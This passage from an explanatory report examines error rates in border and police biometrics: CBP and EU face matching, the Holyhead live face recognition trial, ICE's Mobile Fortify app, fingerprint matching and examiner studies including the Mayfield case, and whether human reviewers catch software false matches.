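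If the 98% refers to passengers whose pictures the system compared, it compared about 87 of every 100 passengers and failed to match fewer than two of them. The other 13 never had a proper comparison, so more accurate matching would have done almost nothing for them.

US citizens had the lowest confirmation rate in the pilot, according to the campaign group EPIC's *Inspector General Report* (2018). One possible reason is that the government holds fewer pictures of them than of foreign visitors, who supply photographs for visas and at earlier crossings.

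In 2020 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CBP was still missing its goal of photographing 97% of departing travellers because airlines did not consistently photograph everyone. CBP monitored the system's performance but had no alert to tell officials when it fell below the minimum requirements. In 2022 a GAO director told Congress that the exit systems, by then at 32 airports, exceeded their accuracy goals but still did not photograph enough travellers, according to Biometric Update's *A sketchy assessment of US border facial recognition systems*.

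CBP's current targets are a true acceptance rate of at least 97% and a false acceptance rate of no more than 0.1%. Its own analysis puts the actual rates at 98% or more and 0.02%. According to the Federal Register rule, subtracting 98% from 100% does not give the matcher's miss rate. The calculation is described as naive in a NIST report cited in the rule, because it does not account for travellers who were not photographed or those who matched on a later attempt. Some travellers also have no picture in the gallery, such as first-time visitors who do not need a visa and people whose details on the passenger list are wrong.

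The rule also ends earlier age exemptions, so CBP can now photograph foreign children under 14. CBP set its targets for the narrower group of travellers covered before the change. Because children's faces change quickly, DHS proposes to photograph them more often.

DHS OIG's *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022) examines whether officers followed the rules when face matching flagged a discrepancy on arrival. The inspector general analysed records of all 51.1 million travellers whom CBP processed with face matching at airports between May 2019 and September 2021, and found that officers had complied. According to HSToday, officers sent about 23,000 travellers aged 14 or over to secondary inspection, or about one in 2,200 of all those processed.

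Some of the 23,000 may have been impostors, so that is not an error rate. At a 2% failure rate, the system would have failed to match about a million arriving travellers, so officers must have settled nearly all of those cases at the desk. CBP has also removed officers' ability to override a mismatch, according to Nextgov's *Airport facial recognition is improving, DHS watchdog says* (2022).

### Impostors

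At a flight gate, an impostor with a borrowed passport is on the passenger list under the owner's name, so the gallery holds photos of the owner, and the impostor has to look enough like them to match. CBP had identified 46 alleged impostors at airports and 916 at pedestrian crossings by the time of its 2021 annual report, according to Biometric Update's *2021 a good year facial recognition at US ports*.

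These figures do not show how many impostors got through. CBP states its target for false acceptances as a share of all travellers covered, nearly all of whom are genuine, so a rate of 0.02% does not mean that only one impostor in 5,000 succeeds. A person who borrows a passport will also try to find one whose owner is of the same sex and similar in age and appearance, and false matches are far more common between such people than between random strangers. An impostor's chance of success is therefore probably higher than the published rate, perhaps much higher.

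### Results by demographic group

DHS has two kinds of evidence on whether error rates differ between groups of travellers. CBP tested statistically whether match rates in its operational records vary with age, sex or nationality by more than chance would explain, and reports no measurable differences. However, it does not record travellers' race and uses citizenship instead. This may work for comparing visitors from Nigeria with visitors from Poland, but it puts Black and white Americans in one group, so it cannot detect a difference between them.

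Tests with volunteers can show whether accuracy varies by race or skin tone, because the volunteers state their own race and testers can measure their skin tone. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its latest results in January 2025. It ran a scenario test, with more than 1,600 volunteers, of the cameras that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to compare passengers with their identity documents. Both taking the picture and matching it worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant variation by age, gender, race or skin tone, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025).

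Other systems did slightly worse. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* quotes results for several CBP uses, in which matching success varied by up to 2 or 3 percentage points with skin tone, race and age. The lowest success rate for any group was 97%.

DHS designed that round of tests to reliably detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more. When failures are rare, such tests can miss large relative differences between groups. If 1% of one group and 3% of another failed to match, the second group would have three times the failure rate, but the tests could not reliably detect the 2-point gap. DHS notes that it cannot tell whether the measured differences are real. The results are also success rates, so they do not show whether impostors from some groups are more likely to pass.

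The largest differences between groups arose before matching began. A prototype for TSA's PreCheck programme first checks that a picture contains a face. This step succeeded 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the group, and MeriTalk reports that it worked less well for volunteers with darker skin. TSA responded by letting staff take the picture manually, which adds two or three seconds.

In DHS's earlier trials of commercial systems, accuracy also seemed to depend on the camera. In 2021, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 26 of 50 combinations of camera and matcher identified more than 99% of submitted pictures of people without masks, and only three did so with masks. The median system did worse for women, Black volunteers and people with darker skin. In 2022, most of the combinations that met DHS's 95% target for groups of two did better for women than for men, and one camera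 system gave better results for darker skin with every matcher. Which group gets better results can change with the equipment, so a buyer needs to test the camera and matcher together.

### Europe's error limits

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU when they cross its external borders. It stores a face image and prints from four fingers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets maximum miss rates for the system at a fixed rate of false positives.

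| Task | False positive rate | Face alone | Fingerprints alone | Face and fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | FMR of 0.05% | Under 1% missed | Under 0.5% missed | No limit given |
| Identification | FPIR of 0.1% | No limit given | Under 1.5% missed | Under 1% missed |

These limits are lenient by current standards for face verification. An FMR of 0.05% is one in 2,000, while NIST's test of border photographs uses one in a million. Even at that stricter setting, the matcher ranked 112th in March 2026 missed only 1.08% of genuine matches. A modern matcher should meet the EU limit easily if the pictures are good. The Decision requires at least 120 pixels between the eyes in live images, but its quality threshold is not compulsory for pictures that officers take only to verify someone already registered.

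There is no limit for identification by face alone because border officers must always include fingerprints when they search by face. Police may search with only a face for law enforcement purposes. They can receive up to 200 candidates, followed by another 200 if they confirm that the first batch contained no match.

The Decision also prescribes a way to measure errors in real use. After verifying a traveller, the system searches every record except that traveller's, so any match must be false. To measure misses, it repeats the search with the traveller's record included and checks whether it finds the traveller. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, must take these measurements at least monthly. This solves much of the problem of not knowing who is in front of the camera, but the Decision acknowledges that an impostor could be among the supposedly genuine pairs.

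The regulation that created the EES defines the false positive identification rate (FPIR) as the share of returned matches that are wrong, but the measuring procedure uses the share of searches with no true match that return a false one. Suppose officers search for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are already registered. At the permitted rates, the system would find about 990 of the 1,000 and wrongly match 99 of the others. The FPIR would be 0.1% under the measuring procedure but about 9% under the regulation's definition. Each of those 99 people could be linked to a stranger's record, which might include an overstay or a refusal of entry.

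### The Holyhead trial

The Home Office's Immigration Enforcement service has tried live face recognition at Holyhead in north Wales, the main port for ferries from Ireland. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) describes the trial, in which passengers walk past the cameras without having to pose. South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police supplied equipment and technical help, according to Greenberg's *Live Facial Recognition To Be Trialled At UK Border*. The Home Office policy for these deployments limits the search to people returning in breach of a deportation order and people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime.

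The totals below come from the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), which also covers later deployments.

| Dates | People on the watchlist | Faces scanned | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November 2025 | 1,942 | 2,038 | 0 |
| 27–29 November 2025 | About 4,867 | 5,474 | 2, both recorded as correct |
| 24–26 February 2026 | 6,535 | 2,752 | 0 |

The first deployment covered ten sailings. One of the two alerts in late November led to an arrest. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that the six days in November cost £50,000.

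Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* treats the absence of false alerts as the more important result, but the Holyhead trial was too small to estimate the false-alert rate well. Zero false alerts in 10,264 faces is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 3,400, about 90 times the Metropolitan Police's rate. At the Met's rate, the chance of even one false alert in the trial was about 3%.

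As in the London railway trial, the small number of alerts could mean either that people on the watchlist were absent or that the system missed them. Two of the February entries list an arrest but no alert, and don't explain how officers found the person. If either person was on the watchlist and walked past the camera, the system missed them.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses border face matching on the street through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app in June 2025, drawing on leaked emails. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app runs the picture through the system that CBP normally uses for people entering or leaving the country. ICE told its officers to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration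 Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

The matching algorithm in ICE's Mobile Fortify app may be strong. CBP says the developer of its border algorithm ranks in the top five in most categories of NIST's search tests, and the Wikipedia article *Mobile Fortify* reports that a DHS inventory names NEC as the app's vendor. But CBP attributes its accuracy at the border to good cameras, proper lighting and very small galleries of high-quality pictures, and an officer using the app on the street has none of these. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* reports that the app has access to more than 200 million images in several government databases.

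At the FMR of one in a million used above, an average of 200 wrong images would score at or above the threshold in a search of 200 million. The real number depends on the app's threshold and on whether the app adjusts scores for gallery size, but CBP's border figures clearly do not apply to such a search.

DHS's January 2026 inventory of AI systems included the information the GAO looked for but gave few details of how immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

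The best-documented error comes from a CBP official's testimony, which 404 Media obtained. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that officers used ICE's app to scan a woman twice after detaining her during an immigration raid, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. Because the names differed, the officers could have told that at least one was wrong, which a single scan would not have revealed. One case cannot give an error rate, but it shows that the app can misidentify someone whom an officer scans in person.

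The larger dispute is about how much weight officers give a result. 404 Media reports that ICE has called the app's result a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. According to Common Dreams, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee said that an officer may disregard even a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as an alien. In a letter opposing the app, EPIC (2025) and other groups point out that CBP, which developed it, does not treat a face match as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem. Under CBP's own rule for border checks, face comparison alone does not determine whether a traveller may enter.

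Records obtained by WIRED and summarised in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* indicate that Mobile Fortify does not verify anyone's identity, although DHS presents the app as a way to identify people. Elsewhere, DHS does require a further check. It told the public in January 2025 that investigators at Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, must review and corroborate face recognition leads before taking enforcement action.

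Even a correct match does not prove immigration status, because the record attached to the face may be out of date, for example if the person has since become a citizen. Officers outside ICE could soon make any such errors too. The agency plans to give a face-scanning app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, according to Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*.

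### What each error costs

A genuine traveller whose face fails to match usually gets a manual passport check. CBP acknowledges that some travellers have suffered improper delays or worse, and it directs them to a complaints service. If an impostor gets through, the state may never find out. If the app wrongly matches a resident to someone who is deportable, the resident can be detained, and the officer may not accept documents that would settle the matter at an airport.

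Small error rates in the street can do more harm than larger ones at the border. Suppose a border system fails to match 2% of 100,000 genuine travellers. Staff then have to check 2,000 passports. Suppose officers also scan 100,000 people in the street, half of whom are in none of the databases, using an app with a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, the limit for the EU's Entry/Exit System. The app would match 50 of those people to a stranger's identity. Most of the 50 might be free to go within minutes if officers treated each result as a lead and checked it against documents, but all 50 could be detained if officers treated the results as definitive.

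## How accurate is fingerprint matching, by machine and by examiner?

With clean prints from several fingers, fingerprint software can miss fewer than one person in 1,000 when searching a database of millions. With marks from crime scenes, two current matchers missed the right person 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the marks. An examiner then has to decide whether any of the candidates the software returns is the right person. In the largest tests, examiners wrongly identified someone in 0.1% to 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, but the rate can exceed 15% when the two prints are unusually alike.

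### Clean prints

The simplest task is a one-to-one check, such as comparing a traveller's finger with the print stored for a visa. In NIST's *Comparison to MINEX III*, a matcher from the US firm ROC using a single index finger rejected 0.17% of genuine pairs at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000. That FMR is 100 times looser than the one in a million NIST uses for border photographs, so the result does not show that matching one finger is more accurate than matching a face.

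Comparing more than one finger allows a stricter standard. At that setting, a stranger would match on two fingers only once in 100 million comparisons if the results were independent, but they are not fully independent because worn or dry skin tends to affect the whole hand.

NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) reports how software that NEC submitted in June 2026 performed on ten-print searches and similar searches with fewer fingers. The table shows the share of mated searches that failed at two false positive identification rates (FPIRs).

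| Prints compared | People in gallery | Missed at FPIR of 0.1% | Missed at FPIR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both index fingers | 1.6 million | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Four fingers of the left hand | 3 million | 0.30% | 0.16% |
| Four fingers of the right hand | 3 million | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| Ten fingers, pressed flat | 5 million | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| Ten fingers, rolled | 5 million | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Each row is based on about 10,000 mated searches, so a miss rate of 0.01% means about one failed search. Searches using two index fingers were more accurate than those using four fingers of one hand, perhaps because the software first had to separate the four fingers in a single image.

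In 2025, NIST relaunched its 2012 fingerprint test using the same prints. In Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*, the supplier Idemia says its accuracy has improved five- to tenfold since 2012. The test covers only the algorithms at the core of a fingerprint system, according to NIST's *FRIF TE Exemplar One-to-Many (FRIF TE E1N)* (2024).

### Border and immigration databases

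Biometric Update's *Idemia scores top fingerprint biometric accuracy marks across PFT III datasets* reports that in January 2024 the best one-to-one algorithms rejected about 0.5% of genuine pairs from US border and visa records, at a false match rate of one in 10,000. For police prints, the lowest rejection rates were about 0.4% for the Arizona Department of Public Safety's set and 0.6% for the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's.

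These tests use stored images, so they leave out travellers whose prints the scanner could not capture. Manual work, old age and some skin conditions can wear ridges down until a scanner records little usable detail. Dry or wet skin, a dirty scanner or a hurried officer can also spoil the capture of a finger with clear ridges.

Children's ridges are small and closely spaced, and the spacing grows with the child, so a print taken at six can be hard to match at twelve. This matters for Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum and irregular migration, because new rules lower the minimum age for taking prints from 14 to six. A missed match can hide an earlier asylum claim, while a false match can make it appear that an applicant claimed asylum in a country where they never applied.

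The EU's Entry/Exit System, which stores four fingerprints per visitor, is allowed to miss up to 1.5% of registered people at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%. In laboratory tests at the same FPIR, NEC's software missed 0.17% to 0.30% using four fingers of one hand. The EU limit leaves considerable room for poorer-quality prints, but a system that only just met it would miss at least five times as many people as NEC's software did.

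A correct fingerprint match can also lead to the wrong file. Staff may save one person's prints under another's name, or create two records for the same person. NIST's data probably contain such errors. When NIST tested searches of five million people using ten flat prints, NEC's software ranked another record above the right one in about 28 of every 10,000 searches for people who were in the database. In about 24 of those 28, the right record came second. Many of the top records probably belonged to the same person under another identity, because it is very unlikely that so many strangers had ten fingers more similar to the searched prints than the person's own. In an immigration database, a record-keeping error could attach a stranger's deportation order to someone whose prints the software had matched correctly.

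### Why crime-scene marks are harder

Examiners compare fingerprint ridges at three levels of detail. The overall pattern, such as a loop or a whorl, can rule people out, but too many people share each pattern for it to identify anyone. The minutiae, where ridges end or split, are much more distinctive when enough of them appear in the same arrangement in both prints. The finest details, pores and the shapes of ridge edges, may look different from one touch to the next.

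A latent print may show only a small part of the finger's ridge pattern. A sliding finger stretches or smears the ridges, two touches can overlap, and the surface may have its own pattern. Some methods of making a print visible show the ridges as light instead of dark.

Tests of two matchers show how much the results depend on the marks. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) covers software from Innovatrics, and NIST's *ELFT Report Card* (2026) covers software from ROC. Both matchers searched a gallery of about 1.6 million people in July 2026, with no threshold.

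| Source of the marks | Searches | Innovatrics: right person not first | Innovatrics: not in top 100 | ROC: right person not first | ROC: not in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved FBI cases | 516 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| US Defense Department operations | 5,257 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Research collection | 2,272 | 25.1% | 21.5% | 33.7% | 28.3% |

The way NIST obtained the marks may explain much of this gap. A mark enters the FBI set only if examiners have confirmed whose it is, which favours marks that are easy to match. The organisers of the research collection knew who had left each mark, so that set can include marks that nobody would have matched in casework. Even so, certified examiners had judged the research marks "of value for identification", according to NIST's *New ELFT Dataset* (2026).

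An agency's choice of figure therefore matters a lot. NIST's *ROC · ROC SDK v3.16.0* (2026), a one-page summary for buyers, reports a 98.9% hit rate for the ROC software on 285 of the solved FBI marks. On the research marks, the same software ranked the right person first only 66% of the time.

Longer candidate lists add few correct matches. With the research marks, extending Innovatrics' list from one candidate to 100 found the right person in fewer than four more searches out of 100. Longer lists also give examiners more strangers' prints to reject, and a candidate's position on the list may influence the examiner's decision.

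The Innovatrics results also suggest that the software uses more than the features examiners annotate. For 285 FBI marks, it failed to rank the correct print first 21% of the time when it had only the examiners' annotations, but 0.7% of the time when it had only the image. Adding the annotations to the image did not improve the results.

### The examiner's decision and the Mayfield case

Most examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner analyses the mark and may reject it as having no value. Otherwise she compares it with a candidate's print and evaluates the similarities and differences. She can conclude that the same person left both (an identification), that different people did (an exclusion), or that the evidence is inconclusive. A second examiner then verifies the conclusion, though many laboratories verify only identifications.

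In 2004 this process failed in a prominent FBI investigation. On 11 March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a mark on a plastic bag containing detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose database returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

An FBI examiner identified the mark as Mayfield's. A second examiner, who knew of that conclusion, verified it, and the head of the unit agreed. A 2006 review by the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the two prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten minutiae in corresponding positions. But it also found that after seeing features in Mayfield's clear print, the examiners began to find them in the blurred mark, where they were not present. They also relied on tiny details that the mark did not show reliably. When one part of the mark did not fit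 Mayfield's finger at all, they explained it as a separate touch.

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory did not properly re-examine the mark and instead sent an examiner to Madrid to explain its identification. The FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court also identified the mark as his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the mark to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. A judge released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

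Mayfield is a Muslim, and in a child custody dispute he had represented a man convicted in a terrorism case. The inspector general found that the examiners did not know these facts when they first identified him, but that learning them may have contributed to their later failure to reconsider the identification.

Four experts wrongly identified Mayfield, but the later ones each knew that someone had already identified him. Because their decisions were not independent, their agreement was much weaker evidence than four separate conclusions would have been.

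### Why larger databases produce closer non-matches

A close non-match is a pair of prints from different people that share many features and have few visible differences. A database search is an efficient way to find one. Suppose one finger in 100 million resembles a particular mark closely enough to mislead an examiner. A database of prints from 1.6 million people covers about 16 million fingers and has about a 15% chance of including such a finger. The FBI database behind the 2011 study described below covered 58 million people, or 580 million fingers. A database of that size would be expected to include about six such fingers, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

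Search software ranks prints by their similarity to the mark, so strangers' prints that closely resemble it appear near the top of the list. If a suspect is innocent, an examiner is comparing the mark with a random stranger's print when a witness identified the suspect, but with one of the most similar prints among millions when a database search did. The same number of matching minutiae is therefore weaker evidence when a search produced the candidate, particularly if the person who left the mark may not be in the database.

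In Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (Duke Law, 2020), 125 fingerprint agencies took a mandatory proficiency test that included two close non-matches, which are pairs of similar prints from different fingers. On one pair, 17 of 107 responses (15.9%) were false positives, and on the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) were. Results from two pairs cannot give an average error rate for casework, but they show that an examiner's risk of error can be many times higher on a misleading pair than on an ordinary one.

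### Tests with known answers

After the Mayfield error, an FBI committee recommended testing examiners on prints whose source the researchers knew. Such tests are called black-box studies because they measure examiners' conclusions without prescribing or recording how they reach them. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 520 mated pairs (from the same finger) and 224 non-mated pairs (from different fingers). The non-mated pairs were difficult comparisons from FBI database searches.

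Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 non-mated comparisons, a false positive rate of 0.15%, which the study rounds to 0.1%. They wrongly excluded the right person in 7.5% of mated comparisons, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. This caution fits a profession that regards a false identification as the worse error, but a wrong exclusion can also hide a culprit or remove evidence that would clear an innocent suspect.

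No two examiners made the same false identification, so Ulery and colleagues argue that blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion, should be highly effective. If wrong exclusions were independent, two examiners would both make one in about 0.56% of mated comparisons (those between prints from the same finger). Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%, because many examiners make errors on the same pairs. Blind verification would still have caught most wrong exclusions.

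The FBI has since moved to a larger database with better search software. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs from searches of the new system. Each examiner received 20 mated and 80 non-mated pairs but did not know the proportions. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports a total of 2,830 responses to mated pairs and 11,394 to non-mated pairs.

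| Response | Mated pairs | Non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Mark of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased false identifications, and suggest that laboratories' precautions may be working. One participant made most of the false identifications, which totaled about 23 based on rounded figures. The other 155 examiners together therefore made no more than about 11, a rate of 0.1% or less, so the average rate doesn't describe either that participant or the others well. As in 2011, no two examiners made the same false identification, but for 15% of the wrong exclusions, another examiner made the same error.

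As with face matching, the false positive rate is the share of non-mated pairs that are wrongly identified as matches, not the share of identifications that are wrong. The National Institute of Justice's *History and legacy latent fingerprint black box study* mistakenly describes the 2011 rate as one error in every 1,000 identifications. In the 2011 study, about one identification in 500 was wrong. In the 2025 study, it was about one in 80, mainly because four-fifths of the pairs were non-mated, which gave examiners far more opportunities for a false identification.

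### What to do with inconclusive answers

Researchers disagree about whether error rates should include inconclusive answers. The table shows the 2025 results recalculated in four ways.

| Treatment | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every response in the denominator | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Leave out marks of no value | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| Leave out marks of no value and inconclusives | 0.3% | 6.3% |
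| Leave out marks of no value and count inconclusives as errors | 16% | 26% |

Every row is calculated from the same examiners' answers. The 2011 rates exclude marks of no value from the denominator but include inconclusives, so the 2011 figure of 7.5% is most closely comparable to 5.0% in 2025. Comparing 7.5% with the published 2025 figure of 4.2% exaggerates the improvement.

The case for counting inconclusive answers as errors is that examiners could otherwise avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" on every hard comparison. An examiner who gave that answer every time would have an error rate of zero without ever deciding whether two prints matched. Examiners may also choose it more often in a test than at work because they know researchers will check their answers. If so, the test misses some of the errors they would make in casework.

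Some marks do not contain enough information to distinguish two people, and reporting this is the correct answer. Counting that answer as an error would reward guessing. It would also count an answer that accuses nobody the same as a false identification, which is how an error rate of 0.2% becomes 16%.

An error rate that excludes inconclusive responses measures only how often definite conclusions were wrong for each type of pair. That is closer to what a court needs when an examiner has made an identification. But it doesn't show how often examiners reach a conclusion at all, so a study should report the counts for every type of response, from which readers can calculate the rates.

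Other examiners' answers can help to separate justified caution from missed evidence. In 2011, in 23% of decisions on mated pairs, the examiner did not make an identification but at least one other examiner correctly identified the same pair. In 4.8% of decisions, most of the other examiners correctly identified the pair. The 4.8% figure is a better measure of lost identifications, though a majority can be wrong about what conclusion a mark can support.

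Examiners also sometimes reach a different decision when they compare the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the decisions they changed became inconclusive.

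### How the evidence compares with that for faces

Fingerprint evidence has some advantages over face recognition. Ridge patterns stay largely the same through adult life, apart from wear and scars, while faces age. The black-box studies have also tested hundreds of practising examiners on the decision they make after a search, whereas NIST's face tests cover only the score or candidate list.

Experts disagree about whether those studies are enough to validate the practice. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded from two studies that latent print examination is valid in principle, but warned that its false positive rate was substantial. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that examiners can be very accurate but argue that nobody has validated a method. ACE-V specifies the order of steps but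 not how many features an identification requires, and much of the research comes from one group working with the FBI.

Their objection is strongest when a court applies a group's average to one examiner. In the 2011 study, individual examiners reached a conclusion on from 15% to 64% of the mated pairs, so they were clearly not applying the same standard. A black-box study can still measure how a group performs when its examiners don't share a method, but it gives little reason to expect the same rate from an examiner with different criteria.

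The error rate in casework is as uncertain for latent prints as for face searches. Participants in the black-box studies knew they were taking a test, and most had volunteered. The studies also left out verification and other safeguards. Actual laboratories could therefore have higher or lower error rates.

Blind testing comes closer to measuring a laboratory's real performance, because examiners handle the test marks as if they were casework. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports on such tests in a working laboratory. Examiners made no false identifications, and when the database search returned the right person, they wrongly rejected that person only twice. They reported no match for 41% of the marks, although the people who left them were in the database. The software had usually failed to return the right person, so a study that tested only the examiners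 would have missed most of the laboratory's errors.

A false identification in casework is harder to find. Mayfield's was discovered because another country's police had examined the same mark and eventually matched it to Daoud. If they had not had Daoud's prints, the FBI would still have had four experts who agreed that the mark was Mayfield's, and no known source to prove them wrong.

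## Do human reviewers catch the machine's false matches?

In experiments, human reviewers catch most of the false matches that face recognition software makes, but they accept between a twelfth and a fifth of them. They accept more when the two faces are very alike. They also reject many correct matches. Passport staff who do this work every day were wrong about half the time when they had to choose among several lookalikes on a candidate list.

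Police forces and ministers cite human review when they defend the technology. The Home Office says that a "specially trained operator" assesses the results of retrospective searches. Under British Transport Police's *LFR policy* (2026), a trained member of staff decides whether to act on each live alert. When asked about biased software, a minister stressed that algorithms do not make decisions and that manual safeguards exist, according to a committee letter published by the UK Parliament. But Thames Valley Police consulted none of its roughly 40 trained super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, before a mistaken arrest, according to a trainer quoted by the New Statesman (2026).

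### A test built from the software's own errors

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested people on pairs of strangers that current software confuses. They ran four commercial algorithms on portraits of about 2,090 people and sorted the highest-scoring pairs of strangers into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs chosen with one of the algorithms, nine of different people and three of the same person.

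| Pairs | Strictest threshold passed (FMR) | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, loosest band | 1 in 1,000 | 8.5% |
| Different people, middle band | 1 in 10,000 | About 10% |
| Different people, strictest band | 1 in 100,000 | 21% |
| Same person | 1 in a million | 67% |

The middle figure is calculated from the study's other statistics. Answers of "not sure" count as "different people".

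Reviewers missed more than twice the share of errors in the strictest band as in the loosest because the strict threshold left only near-doubles, who tend to fool people too. A loose threshold also lets through many strangers who are only moderately alike, and a person can usually tell those apart.

A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors overall. The table shows this for a matcher that makes 10 million comparisons between strangers. It applies the reviewers' acceptance rates to the false matches in each band. For the few pairs that would pass even the one-in-a-million threshold, it uses an assumed rate of 21%, which is probably too low.

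| Threshold (FMR) | False matches by the software | False matches accepted by a reviewer | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | About 880 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | About 110 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 21 | 21% |

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make reviewers less effective in police work. That is true for each match a reviewer sees, but it is not a reason to loosen the threshold, because in this example moving from the loosest setting to the strictest cuts accepted false matches by a factor of about 40.

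The share of false matches that reviewers accepted also varied by algorithm. In the strictest band, judging by the published statistics, they accepted about 17% of the false pairs from two of the algorithms and about 29% from the worst, though all four algorithms missed no more than 1% of true matches at these thresholds. With only three pairs per algorithm in each band, one unusually convincing pair could account for much of that difference.

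### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

The error rate of the whole system depends on how often reviewers accept the false pairs that the software passes to them. If a matcher has a false match rate of one in 100,000 and reviewers accept 21% of false pairs, as in the strictest band, the combined rate is 0.00001 × 0.21, or about one in 480,000. Using the 8.5% from the loosest band would give about one in 1.2 million, which is too low by a factor of two and a half, because reviewers never see pairs from that band at this matcher's threshold.

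Multiplying the software's error rate by the reviewer's is valid only if the reviewer's rate was measured on pairs that the software wrongly matched. An ordinary face-matching test does not provide that rate, because software and people both judge by facial appearance and so tend to find the same strangers alike. The reviewer's judgment is also not independent of the software's when the reviewer knows what the software concluded.

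The experiment differs from police work. The volunteers had no training, and Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better. The researchers also used the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so a typical pair would be easier to judge. For the true pairs, they used the lowest-scoring ones available, which may be why reviewers recognised only 67% of them.

On the other hand, the photographs were sharp, front-on and evenly lit, and the volunteers did not see the algorithm's result. A police gallery of millions also contains closer lookalikes than a set of 2,090 people. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers readier to answer "different". An officer working with live face recognition mostly sees true matches, since only about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts was false. Other experiments have found that people miss more mismatches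 when they are rare.

### Choosing from a candidate list

A retrospective search usually gives the reviewer a list of faces, which is harder to judge than a single pair. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people do this with real Australian passport photographs. For each passport applicant, Cognitec software searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, taken almost ten years before for adults. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there.

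Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, report results for super-recognisers on the same kind of test.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Super-recognisers | 7 | 76% |

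Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers did, but would never have caught a fraud. The officers checked an average of 60 lists a day at work. Their accuracy was unrelated to their years of service, and individual scores among passport staff, including the examiners, ranged from 20% to 85%.

The examiners' advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they answered "not there" as often as everyone else but chose a stranger less often, so they found him more often. In a police search, examiners who did the same would protect innocent people and find more culprits. The group was very small, and the difference between examiners and super-recognisers could easily be due to chance.

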